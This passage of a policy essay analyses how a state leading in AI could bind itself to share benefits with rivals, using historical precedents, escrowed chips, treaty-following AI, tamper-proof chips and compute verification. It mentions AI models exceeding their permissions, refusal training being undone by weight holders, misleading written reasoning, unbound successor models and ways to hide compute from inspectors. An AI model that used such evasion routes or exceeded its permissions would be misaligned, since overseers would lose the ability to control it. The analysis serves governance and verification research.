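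Cox thinks the most important change was that Parliament began granting taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William received the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then a year. To measure the difference, Cox takes the revenue that Parliament could let lapse, discounts it for the time until it would lapse, and divides by the monarch's total revenue. The result is 7 percent for James and 69 percent for William and Mary. In 1693, when William badly needed money for the war and his customs revenue was close to expiring, he accepted that Parliament could veto new public debt.

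North and Weingast give more weight than Cox does to the threat of dethroning a king who broke the rules. Cox considers that threat too dangerous and inflexible to use over misspent money. Parliament found it easier to threaten to withhold the king's funds until he dismissed the minister responsible.

A leader in AI might escape this kind of control. If a government depends entirely on taxes that its legislature renews every year, Cox's measure is 91 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. The measure falls to 18 percent if AI companies that the government owns come to supply 80 percent of its revenue without a vote. The public funds that would give governments shares in AI companies could therefore weaken a guarantee, unless the legislature must approve any spending of the dividends.

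The Crown's lenders were also protected because wealthy Englishmen sat in Parliament. Foreigners who bought the same debt shared that protection, but a promise made only to a lagging rival state would have no natural defenders in the leader's legislature.

### American power after 1945

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) applies a similar idea to relations between states. A state that wins a major war gets what he calls a windfall of power. It can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that constrain every state, including itself. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States helped create the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry says such institutions "limit the returns to power," so a state that loses one dispute does not risk losing everything.

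Three features made American power more predictable for its allies. They had a say in decisions through bodies such as NATO, which decides by consensus. They could also follow American politics in congressional debates and the press, lobby officials, and anticipate many policy changes. Finally, leaving became harder as the United States built bases, joint commands and trade around the alliance. Ikenberry thinks such features let democracies bind themselves more firmly than other states can. If China took the lead in AI, its government would find it harder to offer this reassurance.

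The leader benefits because it spends less on coercion and locks in an order that favors it. Ikenberry argues that such a bargain is more likely when power is very unequal, because the leader has more restraint to offer and weak states have more to fear. This argument may not apply to AI, because the leader he describes expects to decline and wants rules that will preserve its advantages, whereas a state with a growing lead in AI might expect to dictate better terms later. Such a state would bind itself only if it doubted that its lead would last or feared what its rivals might do in the meantime.

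Realists, who think that power and interest largely determine how states behave, doubt that institutions restrained the United States at all. Schweller was skeptical of Ikenberry's idea of binding institutions in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, and he, Jervis and Nau continued the dispute in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement*. In Schweller's view, an institution that is independent of strong states is too weak to bind them, and America's allies stayed loyal because they trusted its intentions. He also points out that after the Cold War the United States was free enough to enlarge NATO and send troops to Haiti, Somalia and the Balkans.

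Jervis accepts that an institution will not stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. He thinks institutions matter earlier, by shaping what a state wants and is able to do. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is partly why Germany has no nuclear weapons today, so a German leader could not use one in a crisis. This suggests that the most useful institutions for a guarantee are those that keep the leader in AI from building the means of domination.

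### What American conduct in 2025 and 2026 adds

Schweller proposed a test of the two views. If institutions slowly change what states want, their members should break the rules less often over time, even when the strongest member is declining. If members break the rules more often as that state declines, the realists are probably right.

Recent events mostly support the realists' view. Ikenberry (2019) described the first Trump administration's conduct as a "radical assault" on the postwar order. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, including allies with free-trade agreements. The tariffs exceeded limits the United States had accepted at the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body had stopped working in 2019 because Washington had blocked new judges. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with further tariffs unless Denmark agreed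 to sell Greenland. His administration also left several treaties and organizations that earlier administrations had joined.

But some of the restraints held. Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs within days, after European governments had discussed retaliation and share prices had fallen. The United States remained in NATO, and a 2023 law forbids a president to leave it without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for most of his new tariffs did not authorize them. The same day, he announced a replacement under another law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them.

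One administration's record cannot settle Schweller's test, particularly since people disagree about whether American power is declining. But the episodes do show how well the restraints protected allies. International rules hardly delayed the tariffs. An American court forced the president to change his methods after about ten months, but the tariffs had already done harm by then.

### A promised share of the seabed

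The closest precedent for sharing a windfall concerns metals on the ocean floor. In the 1970s several companies hoped to profit from collecting nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there.

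A company that wanted to mine had to propose a site large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part and reserved it for developing states or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If a company made one part worth 60 and the other 40, the Authority could take the 60. Developing states could therefore get a fair half without agreeing on a price for the whole site, although they depended on the company's survey data.

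A reserved site is of little use to a state that has no mining ships. The original convention provided help for such states, but a 1994 agreement removed most of it.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved sites | Half of each proposed site, by value | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site may claim it if the Enterprise waits too long |
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms | No obligation to sell |
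| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states must fund it | No obligation to fund it |
| Payments by miners | Set in advance, for example 5 percent of the metals' value, rising to 12 percent | Left for later negotiation |

The industrial countries got these changes because the system needed them to take part. President Reagan had refused to sign the convention, and without the industrial countries there would have been few miners and little to share. The 1994 agreement persuaded most of these countries to join. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the convention.

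The reserved sites did have some value. In 2011 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a company that received a contract to explore one of them. The Metals Company, a Canadian business, now owns that company and supplies the technology and money that Nauru lacks.

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licenses for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine an area that a company sponsored by Nauru was already exploring under a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may license mining there on its own, and China said the order violated international law. The United States replied that it had never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

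Congress intended the 1980 law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. It also introduced a small tax on seabed metals to help pay what the United States might owe under such a treaty, but the tax expired in 1990 before anyone had mined commercially. The 2025 order called only for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible.

The United States had never fully accepted a promise to pay, so it did not break one. The developing states made the mistake of relying on a system whose strongest potential member could mine without joining. Members of the convention may refuse to recognize title to metals mined outside the system and may penalize companies that help extract them, but the consequences depend on how many members are willing to confront Washington. A guarantee for AI should require the leader to accept the terms before it can use the technology.

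The cake-cutting rule would also be harder to apply to AI. The two halves of a seabed site do not change after the choice, but if a leader divided its chips into two equal halves and let the lagging party choose, a better model built later could make one half far more valuable.

### Asking Congress before a first strike

Patell and Guest suggest several changes to American institutions that could make a promise of restraint more believable. One is to give Congress more control over a first strike, meaning a surprise attack, nuclear or otherwise, designed to prevent serious retaliation. Under current law, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves.

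Presidents have avoided these limits by defining "hostilities" narrowly. Patell and Guest cite the 2011 bombing of Libya, which the Obama administration argued did not qualify. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on suspected drug boats, partly because its drones flew from ships too far away for anyone to shoot back at the crews. The argument would fit an attack by AI weapons even better. Patell and Guest warn that one proposed law covers only combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, so an automated strike could fall outside it on both grounds.

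Presidents have faced few political consequences for acting without Congress. Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without asking Congress. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, and congressional leaders did not know beforehand. Senate Republicans then blocked a resolution against further action there, with the vice president casting the tie-breaking vote.

A stricter law could require the president to win a majority in both houses of Congress before a first strike. At present Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a war, and if the president vetoes it, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain the veto. A president could still ignore the stricter law, and the strike might be over before Congress met. Removing the president would then require the House to impeach and 67 senators to convict someone who had just defeated the country's main rival.

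A president who wanted to strike anyway would face a larger obstacle inside the armed forces. American officers must disobey orders that are clearly illegal, and an explicit ban on unapproved first strikes would give them firmer grounds to refuse such an order. How much this protects a rival depends on how many officers the president still needs to carry out the attack.

### Secret weapons and covert action

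A rival would worry most about weapons it had never heard of. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects in special access programs, and the secretary of defense can limit reports on some of them to a handful of people on the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose ending this exception to normal reporting for weapons that AI helped to develop.

A president could get round the change by calling a weapon something else or moving the project to an intelligence agency, but either would risk a leak. If 200 people know about an illegal program and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it (an invented figure), the chance that someone does is 87 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Such a law would become easier to evade as AI improved.

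Closer oversight might also fail to reassure a foreign government, which cannot attend secret briefings. The leaders of both parties could publish a yearly statement that they had examined every such program, but a rival might suspect them of hiding a weapon out of patriotism. Patell and Guest add that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

The reporting rules for covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role, have similar gaps. The president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can limit the report to eight leaders of Congress, or delay it and explain later "in a timely fashion." Patell and Guest recommend setting a fixed deadline and removing a provision that lets the president keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days.

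The Iran-Contra affair suggests that evading congressional oversight can have few consequences. In January 1986 President Reagan secretly approved arms sales to Iran and ordered that Congress not be told. Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the sales. Several officials faced criminal charges, but Reagan completed his term, and his successor pardoned six of those involved. A fixed deadline for notifying Congress would have made the violation clearer without making punishment more likely. A president could also avoid the rules on covert action by giving the operation to the military, since Congress has exempted many secret military cyber operations from them.

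### Appointments

Patell and Guest also suggest appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint. Such officials could refuse to plan an attack, or resign and warn the public. But Patell and Guest admit that outsiders may not be able to judge an appointee's views.

The president can also replace most of them at will. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. In February 2025 he also dismissed the country's most senior military officer, which broke no law.

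English kings had dismissed judges in the same way until Parliament required a conviction or a vote of both houses. Similar protection for a few officials who must approve the use of the most dangerous AI systems would make their restraint more reliable. But American courts might reject such a limit on the president's control of the armed forces. A presidential order against first strikes, which Patell and Guest also mention, is weaker still, because the next president can cancel it unilaterally.

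Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. Whether they would be depends on how independent the safeguards are. If five officials each have a 20 percent chance of blocking an illegal strike, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. If the president has chosen all five for loyalty and each has only a 2 percent chance, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

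### Paying foreigners by law

If Congress has to approve payments every year under a promise to share income, it can stop them by doing nothing. The law should instead continue the payments until Congress votes to end them. Funding for dangerous weapons programs, by contrast, should end unless Congress renews it.

A government may withhold a payment even after its legislature has approved it. In August 2025 Trump moved to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. The Supreme Court let his administration withhold about $4 billion of it while a lawsuit continued, and the authority to spend the money expired four days later. The intended recipients were mostly abroad and had little influence over American voters.

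Giving the lagging party claims it can sell may be a partial remedy. Many of the Crown's lenders could sell their claims, so the government could not easily cheat one group alone. If a lagging party could sell its claims to American pension funds, a president who wanted to stop paying that party would also have to stop paying whoever had bought them.

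## Binding machines and posting collateral

Institutional restraints may weaken as AI takes over the work of officials. To convince its rivals that it will keep its promise, a leader could instead post collateral worth more than it would gain by breaking the promise, or build the promise into machines that it cannot easily change.

Patell and Guest describe the strongest of these devices as speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, because doing so would mean giving up part of its sovereignty. But some of the components already exist.

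| Device | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Neutral banks that hold money for states | Holding a leader's AI chips abroad as collateral |
| Defense-only weapons | Codes that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons | Weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks |
| Automatic penalties | UN sanctions that return without a new vote | Machines that disable the leader's own assets |
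| Treaty-following AI | Models that usually follow written rules | Models that reliably refuse illegal orders from their own government |
| Limits built into chips | Chips that encrypt data and can prove which software they run | Tamper-proof chips under the control of several states |
| A joint enforcer run by AI | Nothing comparable | All of it |

### Chips held abroad

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps its side of a deal. Iran and the United States used this method in the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Iran put $1 billion of the assets that Washington was unfreezing into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, and a tribunal in The Hague used the account to pay American claimants. Iran had to top up the account whenever its balance fell below $500 million. The tribunal later found that Iran had failed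 to do so since late 1992, but the money already deposited continued to pay awards.

In that case the weaker state posted the collateral. If a leader in AI posts it for a fixed period, such as ten years, the leader could break its promise as soon as it gets the collateral back. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, because the leader could leave them in escrow indefinitely and still benefit from them. It would keep a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the leader could get its deposit back a fixed number of years after AI reached an agreed level of capability, which would give the lagging party time to catch up or negotiate.

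If the gain from breaking the promise is 50 now and doubles every year, a deposit of 100 is enough for only one year. The leader cannot deposit wealth it does not yet have, as Forethought points out, so it would have to keep adding to the deposit as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. But a government ready to dominate its rivals might accept losing the artifacts.

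If the leader kept a fixed share of its chips abroad, its deposit would grow with its computing power. The faster it could replace those chips, the larger that share must be. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from AI, owes 20 of this to the lagging party, and values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's (all the numbers in this chapter's illustrations are invented). If it breaks its promise, it keeps the 20 a year but loses the income from the chips abroad until it has replaced them.

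| Time the leader needs to replace the chips | Smallest share of its chips that it must keep abroad |
|---|---|
| 2 years | More than all of them |
| 4 years | 58 percent |
| 10 years | 31 percent |
| It never can | 20 percent |

The price of new chips would lower these shares somewhat. Growth would raise them, because more of the payments the leader could withhold would come in later years. Escrow would therefore work much better if the countries that supply the leader's chips also agreed to stop selling to it after a breach.

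The leader might also take the chips back by force. If it has a 60 percent chance of recovering them intact, the deposit has to be two and a half times as large to deter it equally well. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the lagging party. The leader would then have to strike the host and the lagging party at once, which is harder. The host also has to be trustworthy, since it could keep the chips for itself or give in to the leader's threats.

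### Weapons that can only defend

Drexler proposed in 1987 that states build "active shields," weapons with built-in limits on their use in an attack. A shield might fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy attack, so its owner could not use it to start a war. Patell and Guest compare these limits to the code locks on nuclear weapons. But those locks stop a rogue officer, while a shield's limits would have to stop the government that owns it.

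The lagging party would need to know that the limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the leader was not building other weapons without them. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, because a leader with 100 shields and 1,000 ordinary missiles could attack with the missiles.

The shields might even help the leader attack. If the leader struck first and the lagging party fired back, the shields would detect the incoming missiles and shoot them down. To prevent this, the shields would have to stay locked after their owner attacked, and their sensors would have to detect who started the war.

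Both sides would have reasons to fool those sensors. The leader could fake an attack to unlock its shields, and the lagging party could jam the sensors to keep the shields locked during a real attack. Patell and Guest add that each side would argue for a test that it secretly knew how to defeat. They think geographic limits would be easier to agree on. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to determine its location, although someone could still feed it false navigation signals.

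### Automatic penalties and the Iran snapback

A leader could also arrange to lose some of its own assets automatically if it broke its promise. The closest precedent is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear program, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions. If any participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to extend the relief. Any permanent member could veto that extension, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

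France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025. The Council failed to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Russia and China deny that this happened. Russia's representative argued that the United States had left the deal in 2018, and that it and the three European states had lost the right to use the snapback through their own violations. Iran makes a similar argument about the Europeans and says that all the restrictions ended when the resolution expired on October 18, 2025, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. Western governments reply that the sanctions had already returned by then. In 2020, the first Trump administration had also tried to use the snapback,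 two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council rejected the attempt.

The dispute has weakened the penalty. In March 2026 the United States complained that Russia and China were still blocking the sanctions oversight committee, which had no chair. In September Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. The snapback protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not their supervision. A guarantee that copies it should specify who may trigger the penalty, whether a party that has broken the deal loses that right, and who carries out the penalty if a powerful state objects.

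A machine could impose the penalty without a committee. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers if sensors detect that their owner has launched a first strike. The machine could also target weapons or financial systems, and it could lock them temporarily instead of destroying them. Forethought suggests that each side could give AI systems the power to damage its own country's assets if that country broke the deal. But the other side would struggle to verify that such a system would work, since a leader could install a switch that was not connected to anything.

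### False alarms and faked breaches

A fully automatic penalty would leave no role for a person who doubts a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. He was the duty officer when a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. He thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

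When breaches are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the leader breaks its promise in 1 percent of years, and the detector catches 95 percent of breaches but gives a false alarm in 2 percent of the other years. About two thirds of its alarms would be false. If a penalty required two independent detectors of this kind to agree, about 96 percent of penalties would be justified, but the pair would miss about one breach in ten.

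Larger penalties make these errors more expensive. With one detector, a penalty of 100 costs an honest leader about 2 a year on average, and a penalty of 10,000 about 200. A larger penalty also gives the lagging party more reason to fake a breach. Faking an alarm would achieve little if the alarm only delayed a payment, but it could be the best attack available if the alarm shut down the leader's military data centers. A rival able to fake an alarm might also fool both detectors at once.

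The leader could ask for a way to cancel the penalty, as the Security Council could by voting to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Patell and Guest see a dilemma, because a dominant leader might use this override to escape punishment, but without one, a false alarm could become a disaster. A compromise would start with penalties that are easy to reverse, such as locking some chips for a week, and require stronger evidence for each later step. This works better for a late payment than for a surprise attack, which might be over within the week.

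### AI that obeys treaties

Officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it or tell a journalist, but AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might do neither. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. They propose that states build agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

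Before acting, such an agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for parts of the treaty that its task might violate and interpret them, consulting other legal sources or a tribunal's rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

Suppose a treaty requires the leader to pay out a fifth of its AI income, and a minister tells an AI agent to hide some of it in another company. The agent should refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. But the minister could ask a person to hide the income, or use an agent in a department the treaty doesn't cover. Refusing bad orders also doesn't ensure that the leader pays, so the treaty would have to let the agents that handle the payments keep making them even if the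 government objects. This safeguard would become stronger as governments relied more on AI.

Patell and Guest propose the simpler step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty. If the government also had to follow a public procedure to change the document, rivals would have some warning when it dropped the rule.

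AI may not yet be reliable enough for any of this. Its legal skills have improved quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which AI-written arguments, submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025, received average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weak. But *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tested models on the detailed rules for American legal citations, concluded that law-following AI is "not yet technologically ready." A model's written reasoning can also mislead. In another experiment, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law and then used a different method.

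An AI that knows the law may still not obey it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that developers still do not know how to make AI reliably do what its users intend. In 2026 the most capable models usually followed their stated rules, but they sometimes exceeded their permissions, both in tests and in real use. Even rare failures matter if a government can repeat its request. If a model refuses an illegal request 99.9 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a government that asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once.

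Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The leader would normally hold the weights of its own models, so treaty-following AI can bind the leader only if something prevents the leader from retraining them.

### Limits built into chips

The chips that train and run the models could provide that protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a certain size unless several states had approved it. The same states would have to approve changes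 to the rules.

Such chips could offer a compromise between remote access, which the leader can withdraw, and an unrestricted copy of the model. The leader could install an encrypted copy of its model in the lagging party's own data centers. The lagging party could use the model privately and permanently, but not copy it, alter it or pass it on.

The lagging party's access depends on who controls the software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they received an update every few months. If the leader alone could approve updates, it could end the lagging party's access by withholding one. The lagging party should therefore insist that the chips always run the agreed model, even if the two sides cannot agree on the next update.

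Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that each side could build its own monitoring processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their results differed. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only one altered device to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

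A state that can make its own chips could still gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that states would keep such an agreement if three conditions held: cheating gave at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1. A leader certain to win, barring catastrophe, would get 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, by cheating. The agreement's chips therefore have to be in place before the lead becomes decisive.

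Parts of the technology are already on sale. Some AI chips can encrypt the data they process and prove to an outsider which software they are running, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help show where its chips were. But these products lack enclosures that could resist a determined government. Petrie and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that developing the full system could take several years, and Patell and Guest still cited that estimate in February 2026. Petrie and colleagues had hoped the Biden administration's rule on chip exports would create demand for more secure chips, but the Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025.

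### An enforcer that both sides build

Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military force to enforce their deal. In the past, any world police force strong enough to do this would have been the most valuable institution in the world to capture. Forethought thinks an AI-run force might avoid this problem, because both countries would help design the AI and could in principle make it tamper-proof and easy to check.

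The force would have to be very strong. Suppose the leader has 60 units of military strength and the lagging party 40, and each contributes a quarter. The leader keeps 45, the lagging party keeps 30, and the enforcer has 25. Together, the enforcer and the lagging party have 55, which is more than the leader. If the leader's total strength then grows to 160 and it still contributes a quarter, it keeps 120, while the other two together have 80. In general, contributions of a quarter work only while the leader is less than twice as strong as the lagging party. To restrain a leader of any size, each side would have to contribute half of its strength and keep doing so as it grew.

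Few governments would hand half of their military strength to a machine. The two sides would also have to decide who could correct the machine if it misread the treaty. If either side could switch it off, the leader would do so before breaking its promise. If both had to agree to switch it off, the leader could threaten the lagging party until it consented. If neither side could switch it off, both would have to accept its mistakes.

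### Successors without the limits

Most of these devices bind particular machines, and a leader could use those machines to build others that are not bound. A model that refuses to plan an attack might still help train a new model that would not refuse. It might also help with apparently harmless research that leads to a new weapon. Escrow has the same problem, because a leader could use its chips abroad to design better ones and build those at home.

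Patell and Guest consider requiring each AI system to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same limits. This would have to work every time. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of preserving the limits, they have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. If AI speeds up its own development, ten generations might take only a few years.

A system that protects its own rules so firmly could also be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong. This requirement would make correction harder by design, and the same technique could make bad rules permanent.

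The penalties could also apply to building an unbound successor, so that a leader caught training one would lose its collateral before the new system was ready. Even without such a penalty, the leader would have to pay for a second set of machines and hide them. The cost might deter a leader that expected to gain little by breaking its promise. But to stop one that was close to a decisive advantage, the lagging party would have to find the project before it was finished.

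## Checking that the promise is being kept

A lagging party that relies on a guarantee has to check that it receives its full share, that the leader is not secretly building the means to stop paying, and that any device meant to bind the leader still works. Accountants can do much of the first check. The second is far harder because it means searching for a project that may not exist.

### Measuring the share

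Suppose an AI company takes in 1,000 a year and spends 700, leaving a profit of 300. If it pays a sister company abroad another 200 to use patents, it can report a profit of only 100. A promise of 10 percent of profit then pays 10 instead of 30, while a royalty of 3 percent of revenue pays 30 either way.

Under a 1994 agreement for the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project, the foreign investors owed Russia a 6 percent royalty from the start of production, but a share of profits only after they had recovered their costs. In 2005 Shell, which led the project, said the cost would double to about $20 billion, which further delayed Russia's profit share. An overrun has this effect whether the costs are genuine or padded. Russian regulators then threatened to stop the work over environmental damage, and in December 2006 the investors agreed to sell control to the state-owned company Gazprom. Russia could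 apply this pressure because the oil was on its own territory, whereas a lagging party's share would come from data centers in the leader's country.

A company can also reduce the royalties it owes by selling to a related company at a low price. Zambia's tax authority found that Mopani Copper Mines had sold copper too cheaply to its parent company, Glencore, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the tax bill in 2020. Zambia now calculates copper royalties from exchange prices, whatever the seller charged. AI services aren't traded on an exchange, but a contract could value sales to related companies at the price outside customers pay.

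A royalty also pays too little if profits rise sharply. If the company's costs fell to 200, a tenth of its profit would be 80, while the royalty would still be 30. A guarantee could promise whichever is larger. Australia combined the two ideas after large deductions had for years kept many gas exporters from owing its petroleum profits tax. Since July 2023, most deductions can offset no more than 90 percent of a liquefied gas project's income, though the limit applies only from seven years after the year production began. An established project will therefore usually owe something.

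Neither formula covers AI that the leader uses but doesn't sell, for example to design its own weapons or medicines. To address this, the lagging party could ask for a fee on each hour that an advanced chip runs, much as some countries charge mining companies by the ton. The fee would need to rise regularly as each hour of computing became more valuable.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that payments tied to companies' results would require checks on financial data, but do not examine how to carry them out. They say more about access to AI. A leader that provides a model over the internet could use its hardware to produce evidence that the agreed model is running unaltered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish a promise to share a particular model from a promise to share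 the leader's best one. To check the second promise, the lagging party also has to know that the leader has no better model, so it has to rule out hidden projects even if it only wants to know whether it is getting its share.

### What inspectors could learn at known sites

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, break the problem into four questions. Has the leader described its use of computing truthfully? Does that use follow the rules? Are the known data centers doing anything else? Are there data centers that inspectors don't know about? A leader that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations under each of the first three questions but only 30 percent under the fourth, they have about a 30 percent chance of catching that leader.

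The main methods differ in what they can show and how soon they could be ready. The preparation times below draw on both reports, except those for chip counts and inspections, which are rough guesses.

| Method | What it can show | Time to prepare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Whether large numbers are missing | Months for new chips, longer for those already sold | Secret production, and old chips without records |
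| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a known site does more work than the leader declared | From several months to a few years | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site holds the declared equipment | Months, if the leader agrees | Inspectors see only the sites they know about or suspect |
| Records made by the chips | Which models the chips trained or ran | Some features exist now, but new ones would take several years | Skilled attackers can often defeat the security features |
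| Records made by devices on the network | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | From several months to a few years | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Little | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

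Power use is a useful but imprecise measure. A data center that runs secret work alongside its declared work should draw more power than the declared work needs, or finish the declared work suspiciously slowly. But if the power estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues treat thousands of advanced chips running for several months as large-scale AI work, so an error of that size could conceal a serious project.

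Records of computation are more precise. While training a model, the leader would save copies of it at regular intervals, along with the data and code used. Inspectors could pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether they got nearly the same result. If the records for 3 percent of the intervals were false, checking 100 intervals would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. However, a leader might forge records that pass this test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

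Chips that recorded their own activity would give inspectors the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security technology of Intel and its competitor AMD. If a flaw lies in the hardware itself, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

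Harack and colleagues think that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused work, and that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are somewhat less optimistic, and expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A negotiator should plan for the slower estimate, since a leader trying to cheat would be a far more capable opponent than an ordinary hacker.

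Verification methods have had little practical testing. Before 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that tested AI safety using chips designed to keep each side's information private, but those parties were cooperating. The 2026 studies discussed below analyze methods on paper, and none reports a trial between rival states.

### Looking for a hidden project

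A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by exploding one, but no single demonstration can prove that it has none. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. Inspectors can start from what a state has declared, look for inconsistencies, and track something in limited supply, such as AI chips. The more of the world's AI chips they can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be.

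*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) applies this method to the 20.2 million AI chips it counts as produced so far. It traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them and estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Those million chips are about 5 percent of the total, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips. The paper says a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, though it cannot rule one out. Such a site would use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so its owner would have to hide its electricity supply and heat as well as the building.

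The owner could instead spread the work over many small sites or put it somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could train advanced models in undersea data centers, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It notes that nobody has shown whether such sites could work at the required scale. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build underwater, so a state that hired one would add to the number of people who could report the site.

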